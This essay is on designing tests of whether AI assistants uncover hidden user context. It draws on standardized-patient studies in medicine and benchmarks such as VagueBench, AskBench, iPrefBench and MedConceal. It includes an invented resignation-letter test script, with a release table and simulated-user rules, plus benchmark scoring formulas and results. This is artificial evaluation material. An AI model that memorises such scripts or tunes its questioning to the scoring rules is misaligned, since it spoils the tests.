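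The researchers used prices from Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. An unnecessary test cost whatever Medicare would pay for it. When a doctor omitted a necessary treatment, they counted its price as the loss, assuming the treatment was worth at least that much. In the asthma case, the stronger prescription counted as $0, because a patient who couldn't afford the old one wouldn't buy the new one. The error was failing to prescribe a cheaper generic inhaler, which they priced at $163.79 for a month.

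The total cost was about $174,000. Only $8,745, or 5%, came from errors in the plain versions, which a reviewer could have found in the medical record. Among visits with a wrong plan, the median cost was $164 for the plain version, $30 for the version with a medical complication, $231 for the version with a contextual complication and $224 for the version with both.

These are estimates of lost value over 30 days, and the ranking depends heavily on the choice of cases. Doctors who missed the underfed man's lack of food typically ordered an expensive search for cancer, and a different contextual case could have produced a much smaller bill. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, a later paper from the same group, links the $231 to unnecessary tests and therapies, but the original analysis found that most of the cost came from necessary care that doctors had omitted.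 Schwartz and Weiner disclosed in *Uncharted territory* that they owned a company offering this kind of testing, which had not yet paid them anything.

The finding about records is more robust than the dollar figures because it follows from the design. A record contains only what the doctor found out, so it can't show what the doctor missed. Likewise, a judge who sees only a user's request and a polished resignation letter will give the letter a high score. The judge has to know the hidden fact to score the letter correctly.

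### What the matched versions isolate

If the researchers had used only the contextual versions and found appropriate care in 22% of visits, they could not have told whether the doctors were bad at noticing patients' circumstances, at treating asthma and diabetes, or at finding hidden complications of any kind.

The plain version tests the second explanation. Doctors gave appropriate care in 73% of those visits, so most of them could manage the basic condition. The medical version tests the third. The rate fell to 38% there, so much of the difficulty comes from hidden complications in general. The remaining gap, from 38% to 22%, might be specific to context, but it is hard to interpret because the design doesn't make the two kinds of complication equally difficult, and a thyroid problem may be easier to act on than a disabled son.

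The plain version also helps identify doctors who get the right answer by habit. A doctor who switched every asthma patient to a cheaper inhaler at the same strength would pass the contextual version without asking anything, but would fail the plain version, where the patient needs stronger treatment.

The resignation case, an invented example, could use the same design. The user asks for a letter giving one month's notice and adds, "I signed that contract years ago, and the permit paperwork is a pain too." All four versions open with this message.

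| Version | Contract, if asked | Permit, if asked | Appropriate help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One month's notice | Parking permit | The letter as requested |
| Contract problem | Three months' notice | Parking permit | A letter with a later leaving date |
| Permit problem | One month's notice | Residence permit tied to the job | A warning to check the right to stay before sending anything |
| Both | Three months' notice | Residence permit tied to the job | The warning, and a later leaving date |

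All four users open with the same words, so an assistant that asks nothing has no basis for treating them differently. If it put a permit warning in every letter, it would pass the permit version but fail the plain one. An assistant whose help differs consistently and correctly across the versions must have learned something after the opening request.

No internist in the clinical study saw the same asthma patient twice, so the percentages compare groups of visits and show little about any one doctor. The designer of an AI test can switch off an assistant's memory, run all four versions of a case many times each, and see which facts change that assistant's behavior.

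Before running the test, the designer should repeat the pilot's check by giving reviewers all the facts of one version and confirming that they agree on the right help. The designer could also fill the gap left by the 2010 study by showing people only the opening request and counting how many would ask about the permit. If almost nobody would, the cue is too faint to support a claim that the assistant was careless.

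### When the record already contains the facts

If clinicians don't ask about a patient's circumstances, an obvious remedy is to tell them about those circumstances. The 2022 trial by Weiner and colleagues tested this in 452 recorded visits by real patients to 39 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Chicago. Before the visit, each patient filled in a questionnaire about difficulties such as taking medication or keeping appointments, nearly always with a research assistant's help.

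The researchers randomly assigned 177 visits to the intervention and 275 to ordinary care. In the intervention group, a box in the clinician's notes listed the patient's difficulties and the reasons for them, along with cues from the medical record such as missed tests. Some visits also triggered alerts that suggested a suitable response. Clinicians in the ordinary care group saw neither the box nor the alerts.

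| | Ordinary care | Facts in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual cues probed | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Relevant circumstances addressed in the plan | 50.1% | 57.7% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a much larger improvement, from 50% to 75%. The clinicians with the box still left 42% of the relevant circumstances out of their plans, and their patients' problems were no more likely to improve.

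Clinicians were far more likely to act on a circumstance they had uncovered by asking. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that they would include it in the plan were about 62 times as high as for one they had not asked about, with a wide margin of error (22 to 173). The odds were about 9 times as high for circumstances the patient volunteered. Listing a circumstance on the questionnaire made no clear difference.

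The trial gives only weak support for the idea that people use what they discover and ignore what they read, because the researchers randomized whether clinicians got the box, not whether they asked. A clinician who is interested in a patient's life will probably ask more and do more about the answers, and clinicians may be more willing to ask about problems they know how to solve. The questionnaire result also combines the two groups, and the clinicians in the larger group never saw the answers. The randomized comparison is more reliable evidence, and it shows that having the facts in writing helped a little.

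Language models may not share this weakness. In the CRAFT-MD study, GPT-4 did far better when it received the whole case than when it had to ask questions, so it evidently used much of what it read. But nearly every fact in an exam question is relevant, while a mention of a work permit is easy to overlook in a year of saved conversations. A designer can measure this by adding a fifth version of the resignation case, in which the user says in the opening request that their residence depends on the job. If the assistant still writes the plain letter, teaching it to ask more questions won't solve the problem.

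### Four cases for twelve kinds of context

The 2010 study's conclusions about context come from four scenarios. *On paper it was a surgical success* (Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 18 hospital specialists in the Netherlands, uses a list of twelve kinds of context that Weiner's group developed. Six are circumstances: access to care, competing responsibilities, social support, finances, environment and resources. The other six concern the patient's behavior, including skills, emotional state, cultural and spiritual beliefs, and attitudes toward the illness and doctors.

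The unaffordable inhaler falls under finances, the dependent son under competing responsibilities, the confusion over numbers under skills, and the lack of food under finances or resources. No case was built around a patient who distrusts doctors, for example, or whose beliefs conflict with the treatment. Such a patient might give subtler hints or be less willing to explain, and the study can't show how well doctors would have handled that.

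It also cannot show how doctors handle any single kind of context, because it has at most one or two cases for each. The rates of probing differed significantly between cases. If doctors asked about money more often than about a son, money might be easier to discuss, or "I lost my job" might just be a plainer cue than a remark about looking after a child. Separating these explanations would require several cases on each topic, with cues of varying strength.

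It is also unclear what counts as context. The Dutch specialists gave 45 examples of it, and Modderkolk and colleagues judged that 11 were really preferences. In one of these, a woman about to have breast surgery did not want resuscitation under any circumstances. A doctor in another interview had learned both a patient's preference and the background to it. The patient refused an operation for a tumor on her lip. She had worked in fashion, and being able to speak clearly and look presentable mattered more to her than living longer.

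A test of AI assistants has to cover even more than the clinical cases did, because it must also include preferences. Four versions of the resignation letter would show whether an assistant finds out about this user's permit, but not whether it would notice that another user, asking for a cheerful retirement speech, had been forced out.

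## Scripts and rules for releasing information

The four versions of the resignation case differ only in the user's answers. If the user mentions the residence permit unprompted in one run but not in the next, the assistant's score will depend partly on luck. Medical schools prevent this by scripting what the patient says and when.

### What goes into a clinical script

The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Overview of Simulated Office Oral (SOO) Structure and Marking* (2023) includes a complete exam script. The patient is Aurora Enderby-Smith, a history teacher. The candidate knows only her name, her age, and that she is new to the practice. The person playing her always begins, "Doctor, I'm 32 years old and I have developed acne."

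The acne may be a sign of polycystic ovarian syndrome, a hormonal disorder. Enderby-Smith also has new hair growth and irregular periods, and she is trying to get pregnant. Separately, she feels a sinus infection coming on and wants antibiotics, which she has already taken eight times in about two years. The script gives the player answers to the questions a good candidate would ask, including those where the answer is no. For example, her voice, ring size and shoe size have not changed. A player who had to improvise these answers might accidentally describe symptoms of a different disease.

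Several pages of the script have little to do with medicine. For example, Enderby-Smith's parents named her after the Northern Lights, and she spent two years working at a mountain resort. This background helps the player answer unplanned questions in character. In *Simulating 'that jaw drop moment'* (Canty, McBain and colleagues, 2021), actors received a patient's story, cues, thoughts and feelings, but still asked for more background after the first round.

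The College also scripts how Enderby-Smith reacts. She is embarrassed by the acne and thinks it may undermine her authority in the classroom. She will accept leaving without antibiotics if the candidate explains how sinus infections work and has a clear plan in case she gets worse.

Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, list similar components for any case: the situation and backstory, the history, the patient's manner, the signs to simulate, and the cues. The design must be repeatable, and trainers must check that each player is consistent and matches others in the same role. These checks are stricter for a high-stakes exam, where every candidate needs the same patient, than for a practice session, where the player can adapt to the student. The association's leaders still present these standards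 as the field's guide in *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026).

A script for a text consultation is closer to what an AI test needs, because the player can't use facial expressions or voice. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (Song, Gong and colleagues, 2024), ten players consulted 594 doctors in China by text message about hives or a child's diarrhea. The scripts had a background story, an opening statement, the history of the illness as questions and answers, and a closing. They also had lines for insisting on a diagnosis, a prescription or lifestyle advice if the doctor didn't provide it.

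Song and colleagues aimed to cover every question a doctor might ask, but examinees still think of others. In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*, players describe students who try to build rapport by asking the name of the patient's dog, or whether a sheep farmer knows somebody in Port Lincoln. Making up a dog's name does no harm, but the players knew they had to avoid inventing anything that might send the student down a different path. Lewis and colleagues want trainers to give players strategies for unexpected questions, since nobody can write all the answers in advance.

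### Levels of release

A script also has to specify how hard each fact is to get. The University of Aberdeen's *How to Write an OSCE Question* (2020) tells writers to separate what the patient can say freely from what they reveal only when asked a specific question. Facts the patient gives freely should earn few marks or none. In its sample mark sheet for a patient with a cough, finding out about the cough earns nothing, because the candidate's instructions already mention it. Asking about pain earns half a mark, breathlessness one mark, and coughing up blood one and a half.

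Many scripts have only these two levels. In one case from *Tuberculosis diagnosis and management in the public versus private sector*, a study in Mumbai, the patient volunteers a chronic cough. The patient mentions an earlier, unfinished course of tuberculosis treatment only if the doctor asks, and this history raises the possibility of drug resistance. Ramos‐Pibernus, Bermonti‐Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Culturally Sensitive Intervention for Cervical Cancer Screening Promotion*, used the case of a transgender man with pelvic pain and irregular bleeding. The actor described these symptoms but had instructions to reveal five other things, including the character's testosterone use and family history of cervical cancer, only "if prompted".

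"If prompted" doesn't specify what counts as a prompt. "Do you take any hormones?" clearly counts, but "Tell me about your health" might not. One actor played every session in that study and could make the same choice each time. If ten actors play the patient, or a language model does so a thousand times, the script needs a rule for open questions. McGill University's *Standardized patients* tells case writers to supply replies to questions such as "what can you tell me about that?"

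That gives three levels: what the patient volunteers, what an open question brings out, and what takes a specific question. The middle level rewards an examinee who invites the patient to talk, even if the examinee doesn't yet know what to ask about. (Scripts can also make disclosure depend on the examinee's manner or on trust.)

How readily the player releases information can change during the conversation. In the Canadian exam, if the candidate hasn't mentioned the sinus problem with ten minutes left, the player may say, "I also need to get antibiotics for the sinus infection I am getting." With seven minutes left, the player may ask whether anything should be done about her periods. During the last three minutes, the player volunteers nothing new and only answers direct questions. The prompts let a candidate who missed a problem show how they would manage it. But a candidate who discusses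 the sinus infection may not have discovered it, so a scorer measuring elicitation would have to record who raised it.

### VagueBench

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built VagueBench, a test that automatically turns real requests into scripts of this kind. They started with about 100,000 requests that users of a commercial AI assistant had agreed to share, then filtered out greetings, unsafe content, requests that depended on an earlier conversation, and requests with too little detail. A competent assistant could answer the remaining 4,930 well without asking anything.

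Language models then listed the goals (what the user wants done) and details (conditions on how to do it) in each request. The average request had 1.36 goals and 4.63 details. Finally, a model removed some of this information, so that the researchers knew exactly what was missing. Before this step, their example request reads "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications."

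- **Goal hidden:** "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." The details stay and the verb becomes vague. On average, 77% of the original information survives.
- **Most hidden:** "Help me work on this article." Only the topic and perhaps a detail or two remain, and on average 19% of the information survives.

The simulated user is a language model, GLM-5.1, whose instructions contain the user's full need, the part already stated, and a table of hidden items. Each item has trigger words and a reply. In the sample script, the user has typed only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants restaurant recommendations near University Avenue for a business meal, at around $120 a person, preferably with a private room. If the assistant asks about price, budget or spending, the user replies "around $120 per person".

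Five rules govern the replies:

1. If a question matches a hidden item in meaning, the user reveals that item. The exact trigger words aren't necessary.
2. If it matches nothing, the user gives a stock reply such as "I haven't decided yet" or "you decide for me".
3. The user never volunteers anything. A question that comes close to several items but matches only one gets only that one.
4. The user reveals each item once. If the assistant asks again, the user repeats the answer or points out having already given it, and the assistant earns no further credit.
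5. If a question matches several items, the user reveals all of them.

A conversation ends when the assistant answers the request, when it has found everything, or after ten turns. Zhang and colleagues score it in three ways. The first measure, Ask%, is the share of requests to which the assistant's first response is a question. It should be high for vague requests and low for complete ones. The second, the information acquisition rate, applies only when the assistant asks:

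> IAR = (hidden goals found + hidden details found) / max(*T*, 1)

*T* is the number of turns in which the assistant asks questions. If two such turns reveal the restaurant's area, the occasion and the budget, the rate is 3 / 2 = 1.5 details per turn.

The third measure compares the final answer with the full list of goals and details:

> Coverage F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* is the share of the list that the answer covers. *P* is the share of the goals and details in the answer that are on the list, so it falls when the assistant makes things up. An answer that covers four of six items and adds one invented condition has *R* = 0.67, *P* = 0.80 and a coverage score of 0.73.

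The researchers set aside 250 requests for testing, each in one complete form and two vague forms. They tested seven unmodified models, then tried four ways of getting one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask more questions.

| Assistant | Asked first: goal hidden | Asked first: most hidden | Coverage: goal hidden | Coverage: most hidden | Items per turn: most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
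| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| … told to ask when useful | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| … with UoT, a question-planning method | 58.8% | 62.4% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
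| … trained to imitate good conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| … trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Without special instructions or training, no model asked first on more than 11% of the vague requests, and larger models didn't reliably do better. The rates in the last column are uncertain for these models because they asked so rarely. Gemini's 0.80, for example, comes from about nine conversations.

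VagueBench's low rates of asking exclude responses that answer first and then add a question, because it counts those as answers. Such a response might satisfy someone who types "Palo Alto Japanese food" and gets five restaurants and a question about budget. When only the goal is hidden, the assistant can often guess it. For example, most people who ask for five bullet points on an article's economic implications want a summary. Two graduate students judged that nearly all of a sample of 100 vague requests warranted a question, but they could see the complete request beside the vague one. Their judgments confirm that something was missing, but don't show that they would have asked without knowing what it was.

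When requests were complete, telling Qwen3.5-27B that it could ask questions still raised its rate of asking to 42.8%, slightly higher than its rate when the goal was hidden. Zhang and colleagues take the effect of the instruction as evidence that the model already had the ability to ask but underused it. But the model also showed little ability to tell when a question was needed.

The researchers used their training method, DialogGRPO, to teach the assistant to distinguish vague requests from complete ones. They mapped out possible conversations in advance, in which a language model that knew the hidden facts suggested questions and the simulated user answered them. The researchers rewarded each question for the information it drew out immediately and for how good the final answer could be from that point. After training, the assistant asked questions about roughly nine in ten vague requests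 and only 5.2% of complete ones.

Only part of the assistant's improvement in coverage came from asking questions. Training also raised its score from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where there was nothing to find out, so it must also have learned to write answers that mention more of what the user said. It had practiced with a simulated user that followed the same rules as the one in the test, although it also asked more often on AmbigQA, a separate set of ambiguous questions.

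VagueBench is also limited as a test of hidden intent, because the researchers started with complete requests, so every hidden fact is something a real user chose to type. They also rejected requests that exposed private information. The test covers missing details well, but it includes no facts like a concealed gambling debt and few like the residence permit.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a looser rule in a test called AskBench. They remove facts from exam questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects and keep a checklist of what is missing. The simulated user may reveal an item only if the assistant explicitly asks for it, and must reply briefly and in natural language. There are no trigger words or stock replies, so the language model decides what counts as asking. The assistant normally has three turns, and the last must be an answer. Gemini 2.5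 Pro and GPT-4.1, two leading models of 2025, had obtained every missing item in only about 12% of the cases they answered. A much smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained to ask did so in 68%. AskBench also counts conversations in which the assistant asks an unnecessary question after finding everything on the checklist. Irrelevant questions before that point use up turns but are not penalized.

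### A script for the resignation letter

A full script for the resignation case needs the clinical parts and an explicit rule for each fact. This one is for the version in which the permit is the problem. The user isn't hiding it and simply hasn't seen the connection. The background, which the assistant never sees, is:

> You are 34 and have planned deliveries for a furniture company for four years. Your manager keeps changing your shifts, and you have had enough. You don't have another job lined up. You live in the country on a residence permit that the company sponsors. You fill in forms for it every year and think of it as paperwork. It hasn't occurred to you that resigning could affect it.

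The opening message is always the same, and the cue is its last clause:

> Please write me a resignation letter giving one month's notice. I signed that contract years ago, and the permit paperwork is a pain too.

The player then answers from this table:

| Fact | What brings it out | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave with a month's notice | Nothing; the opening states it | None needed |
| Unhappy with shifts, no new job | An open question about the user's situation, or a question about either fact | "They keep changing my shifts. I don't have anything else lined up, I just want out." |
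| Notice period in the contract | A specific question about the contract or notice | "It's one month. I checked." |
| Residence permit tied to the job | A specific question about the permit or paperwork, or about whether leaving affects the right to live or work in the country | "I'm here on a residence permit, and the company sponsors it." |
| What resigning does to the permit | A question about that effect, once the permit has come up | "I don't know. I hadn't thought about it." |
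| Why the user moved to the country | Nothing; this is private | "I'd rather not go into that." |

Other questions get these replies:

- If the assistant wants names or dates for the letter, tell it to leave a blank, or give a date a month away.
- If a question is too vague to answer, say, "What do you mean?"
- If the script doesn't cover a question, say, "I'm not sure." Don't answer "no" if the permit might be the true answer.
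- If the assistant repeats a question, repeat the answer.
- If a message contains more than two questions, answer the first two.

The conversation ends when the assistant supplies a letter. If the assistant has warned the user to check their right to stay, the user says, "I hadn't thought of that. I'll check before I send it." Otherwise the user says, "Thanks, I'll send it today." For the other three versions, the designer changes the background and the replies about the contract and permit. For example, if the permit is for parking, the user says, "It's for parking outside my flat."

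Suppose an assistant responds to the opening by asking, "Is that a residence permit, and does it depend on this job?" Both parts of the question match the permit row, so the user says that the company sponsors it. In its second message, the assistant drafts the letter but tells the user to find out how resigning would affect their right to stay before sending it. The user agrees to check.

Another assistant replies, "Happy to help! Who is the letter for, when is your last day, and why are you leaving?" The user answers the first two questions, leaving the name blank and giving a date a month away. The assistant then asks, "Is there anything else I should know?" Because this question is open, the user complains about the shifts and mentions having no new job. The assistant writes a gracious letter that leaves out the shifts, and the user promises to send it today. VagueBench's first measure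 would still give this assistant credit for opening with a question, even though it asked four questions and missed the only fact that mattered.

### Answering only what the assistant asks

In nearly all of these AI tests, the user is told to answer only what the assistant asks, which makes runs comparable. If the user mentioned the permit unprompted in a third of conversations, an assistant could pass those without noticing that anything was missing, and the designer would need many more runs to tell good assistants from lucky ones.

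Language models are fairly good at following an instruction to answer only what is asked. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that operate a simulated iPhone for a user whose requests leave things out. The assistant can find some of the missing facts in the user's activity history but must ask the user for the others. The researchers checked all 89 answers that the simulated user gave to four of the assistants, and 86 were both accurate and limited to the question. In one of the three failures, the assistant asked about the date, party size and restaurant for a booking, and the simulated user also gave the time.

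However, if a user who answers strictly never volunteers anything and never gets annoyed, an assistant does best by asking about everything. VagueBench's fifth rule makes this easier, although Zhang and colleagues included it so that the simulated user wouldn't penalize an efficient question by splitting up the answer. In the restaurant case, an assistant that asked about all five hidden items in one message would score 5 items per turn, while one that asked about them separately would score 1. AskBench's training has a similar incentive, because a message that covers the whole checklist earns a higher reward than one that covers part of it.

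Zhang and colleagues include the complete requests to detect an assistant that always asks questions, but these don't detect one that asks ten questions when it needs one. Ning and colleagues measure this with a precision score, which is the number of necessary facts the assistant gets from the user divided by the number of things it asks for. Repeated questions, irrelevant questions, and questions that the activity history already answers all lower the score. Claude Sonnet 5 normally obtained 25.7% of the facts that only the user knew, with a precision of 60.4%. When the researchers added a step for clarifying the request before starting work, it obtained 85.0% of these facts, and the share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But its precision fell to 42.5%, so more than half of what it asked for was unnecessary or already known, which success rates alone would not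 have shown.

A weakness of precision is that it counts any question outside the designer's list as wasted. In the resignation case, it would penalize the sensible question of who the letter is for. A designer could list ordinary questions like that one and exclude them from the count. The resignation script's limit of two answers per message is another way to discourage long lists of questions, though it could also penalize an assistant that puts a good question third.

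A script can also miss a good question because its author expected different words. Suppose the trigger words for the permit are "permit", "visa" and "residence", and the assistant asks, "Does anything outside work depend on this job?" If the simulated user finds no match and picks a VagueBench-style stock reply such as "no particular preference", the assistant gets a poor answer that can sound like a denial, and it may reasonably drop the subject.

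Matching by meaning, as Zhang and colleagues do, should reduce this problem, but they don't report how often their simulated user wrongly withholds something. Their human reviewers checked only whether a reply revealed an item, not whether it should have. Ning and colleagues do count wrongly withheld answers as failures, and they instruct their simulated user to ask for clarification when a question is too vague. However, a separate review rated every question the assistants asked as specific, so the simulated user was tested on few awkward ones. To test this further, a designer could write twenty unusual but reasonable questions about the permit and count how often the simulated user releases the relevant information.

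The most basic objection is that people often volunteer information. Someone asked why they are leaving might say, "My shifts are a mess, and I'm sick of doing forms for my visa," but the scripted user never would. Ning and colleagues made the user this reticent deliberately, to measure whether the assistant can recognize on its own what is missing. Such a user is useful for that purpose, but less useful for predicting how often real users would get a bad letter.

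Zhang and colleagues have the opposite concern. They regard their results as a probable upper limit because their scripted user answers every matching question completely and truthfully, while real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse. Both concerns are valid. The scripted user volunteers less than many people do but reveals more when asked, and these two errors may not cancel out.

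A designer can relax the rule and still keep runs comparable by also scripting what the user volunteers and when, as the Canadian exam does with its timed prompts. In the resignation case, if the assistant writes the letter without a warning, the user could ask, "Does it matter that my permit is through work?" The scorer records that the assistant failed to uncover the fact, and the assistant's reply then shows whether it would have known what to do with it.

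## Disclosure that depends on how the question is asked

In the resignation script, the user explains the residence permit as soon as the assistant asks about it. Someone ashamed of a gambling debt may deny it when a budgeting assistant asks, but might admit it if the assistant first explains that the budget will fail unless it includes every repayment, and that many people have debts they don't like to mention.

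Under a fixed question-matching rule, the standardized patient reveals a fact to any examinee who asks about the right topic. If disclosure has to be earned, the way the examinee asks matters too. Earned disclosure is closer to how frightened or embarrassed people behave, but the designer has to decide what earns an answer, and the scores depend on that decision.

### Why patients keep quiet

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults online in two samples, one of all ages and one aged 50 and over. In the first sample, 81% had at some point avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven medically relevant things, compared with 61% in the second. Respondents most commonly withheld that they disagreed with a recommendation (46% in the first sample and 31% in the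 second) or did not understand instructions (32% and 24%).

People who had withheld something could choose several reasons:

| Reason for withholding | All ages | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't want to be judged or lectured | 82% | 64% |
| Embarrassed | 61% | 50% |
| Didn't want to seem a difficult patient | 51% | 38% |
| Didn't want to take up more time | 45% | 36% |
| Didn't think it mattered | 39% | 33% |
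| Didn't want it in the medical record | 35% | 31% |

The survey didn't offer every reason for every omission. For example, people who had hidden a disagreement could not choose fear of a lecture.

These reasons call for different responses. Someone who thought a fact didn't matter may need only a specific question, while someone who expects a lecture may need reassurance first. Asking more kindly doesn't address the objection of someone who doesn't want the fact in their medical record.

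Time runs short partly because of how consultations work. A visit usually deals with one main problem, although patients often bring several, according to *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a 2024 review of research on how doctors and patients talk. The review cites a 2000 study by Barry and colleagues on the "unvoiced" items that can result. The usual remedy is for the doctor to ask early what the patient wants to cover, then agree with them on what to deal with now and what can wait.

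The survey doesn't show how many people would have disclosed more if asked a better question. "Avoided telling" covers both patients who stayed silent and patients who lied when asked, and their explanations may be rationalizations. The answers are also about talking to clinicians. With software, people may worry less about being judged and more about who can read the conversation later.

A relevant question can also steer a patient away from what they were about to say. Savander, Voutilainen and colleagues (2024), in *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, studied real psychiatric intake interviews, in which clinicians take a new patient's history. When a clinician followed a patient's personal disclosure with a routine question, the conversation usually moved to medical or factual matters.

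### A formula for earning an answer

*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) turned earned disclosure into an explicit formula. It uses 300 patient cases built from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors whose credentials moderators have checked. Each case has a chart that the examinee can see and several hidden concerns given only to the simulated patient. The concerns fall into four categories: misconceptions, fear or emotional discomfort, communication barriers, and money or insurance.

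The test has two tasks. In the confirmation task, the examinee tries to uncover as many concerns as possible, then lists them. In the intervention task, the examinee sees the patient's initial preference and a target plan, and must uncover the main concern, address it and guide the patient toward the plan.

The program keeps each concern in one of three states: hidden, revealed or addressed. After every message from the examinee, it does the following:

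1. A language model scores the message from 0 to 1 on ten features. Seven come from established frameworks for studying medical conversations: gathering medical information, responding to emotion, treating the patient as a partner, inviting worries, leaving room to elaborate, explaining why the plan is needed, and dealing with the patient's concerns. The researchers added three more: giving a specific plan with warning signs to watch for, answering the patient's last question, and asking in category labels.
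2. The program measures how far the wording of the message overlaps with the wording of each hidden concern.
3. A formula combines these eleven numbers into a probability, *p*, that the message would bring out that concern. The weights vary somewhat with the category of concern.
4. The program updates a running average of the evidence, *E*:

> new *E* = 0.65 × old *E* + 0.35 × *p*

5. The concern becomes "revealed" when *E* reaches a threshold, or when it stays above a lower threshold for several turns in a row.

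The program blocks any progress on a turn in which the examinee names the categories outright. Otherwise, an examinee could make progress with every patient by reciting all four.

Suppose a patient has injured a knee, lives on a remote island, and can't afford to travel to a specialist. The situation is loosely based on one of the cases, but the messages and probabilities are invented. The evidence starts at zero, and the threshold is 0.20, a value from the study.

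| Turn | Examinee's message | *p* | Evidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How long has your knee been swollen?" | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 2 | "That must make it hard to get around. What worries you about having it looked at?" | 0.35 | 0.145 |
| 3 | "Would it be difficult for you to travel to a specialist?" | 0.50 | 0.269 |

The third message raises the evidence above 0.20, so the patient can now talk about the cost of the trip. If the examinee had instead asked, "Do you have any financial or insurance-related concerns?", the program would probably have blocked the turn, though a real patient might have answered.

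Moving a concern from "revealed" to "addressed" takes longer. The program keeps a second running average of how well the examinee is dealing with the concern. A minimum number of turns must pass after the disclosure, and the examinee must then send several good enough messages in a row.

The running average also rewards persistence. If every message had a *p* of 0.25, the fourth would unlock the concern even if no message mentioned travel or money.

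### Clinicians and models with the same patients

Han and colleagues recruited 159 clinicians through Prolific, an online research platform. Their average age was 31, and about two-thirds had one to five years of experience. They had ten minutes per conversation and knew the patient was an AI. The clinicians averaged 8.2 turns, so the researchers gave each of five models eight turns, then ran a longer version with up to 20.

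Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are general models from large developers, and neither is a current flagship. Qwen-3.5-9B is a small general model, OpenBioLLM-8B is a small medical model, and Doctor-R1 is trained to question patients.

| | Concerns revealed, 8 turns | Concerns revealed, long runs | Main concern addressed, 8 turns | Main concern addressed, up to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (8.2 turns on average) | 55.8% | – | 42.7% | – |
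| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 54.2% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 52.0% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.1% | 93.4% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Doctor-R1 | 34.8% | 76.2% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 25.2% | 7.7% | 12.6% |

At equal length, the clinicians surfaced slightly more concerns than the best model and had a much clearer lead in the intervention task. Clinicians whose first language was English surfaced 68.8% of concerns, compared with 50.4% for the other clinicians. The latter may have found it harder to draw patients out by typing in English, or the scoring model may have given less credit to their wording.

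GPT-5.2 uncovered the fewest concerns in the eight-turn confirmation task but was good at naming them afterward. In 54% of cases, it listed at least one correct concern even though the program had recorded no disclosure. The clinicians did so in 23% of cases. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 relied more on inference than on what patients had disclosed.

However, the judge that matched the lists to the hidden concerns had instructions to accept a match only if the patient had explicitly said something to support it. GPT-5.2's list covered 41% of the concerns, but the program recorded only 25% as revealed. Either the judge accepted matches without that support, or the simulated patient gave away concerns that the program still counted as hidden.

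### Prescribing before probing

With up to 20 turns, Doctor-R1 matched the clinicians' 42.7% success rate in the intervention task, but they often succeeded with different patients. Both succeeded in 63 cases and both failed in 107. Only the clinicians succeeded in 65, and only Doctor-R1 succeeded in another 65.

In the 65 cases where only the clinician succeeded, 89.4% of Doctor-R1's messages offered reassurance or instructions about the plan, and 0.8% probed for a concern. Han and colleagues call this failure "prescribe-before-probing". Clinicians probed in 19.2% of their messages, and their conversations averaged 7.9 turns, compared with 19.3 for Doctor-R1. With the island patient, Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopedic evaluation from the start and never learned why the patient might not go. The clinician asked about cost and travel, then suggested a remote consultation.

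Doctor-R1 did not fail through coldness. Across the intervention task, the scoring model rated 75.9% of its messages as moderately or strongly empathic, against 23.4% of the clinicians' messages. A budgeting assistant could make the same mistake by kindly reassuring a user about a repayment plan without finding out that they owe money to a casino. (Whether warmth deserves marks of its own is a separate scoring question.)

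Probing explains success less clearly than the statistics imply. The same language model labels messages as probes and produces the scores that unlock concerns, so the labels and scores are bound to correlate to some extent. The transcript of the island case is more convincing because a reader can see that the problem never came up.

The intervention task is also a weak test of what examinees do with a concern once they know it. In the longer runs, Doctor-R1 uncovered the main concern in 43.7% of cases and addressed it in 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 33.7% and 33.3%. Given enough turns, examinees that uncovered the concern almost always addressed it. By contrast, the real doctors in the study by Weiner and colleagues usually failed to plan appropriate care even after uncovering the patient's circumstances. A model could share that weakness and still do well on the intervention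 task.

### Skill or the patient model

OpenBioLLM surfaced 94.4% of concerns in the long confirmation runs, far more than the clinicians did in their shorter conversations, but it addressed the main concern in at most 4.0% of intervention cases. It elicited the main concern in only 4.0% of those cases, so it rarely had the chance to address it.

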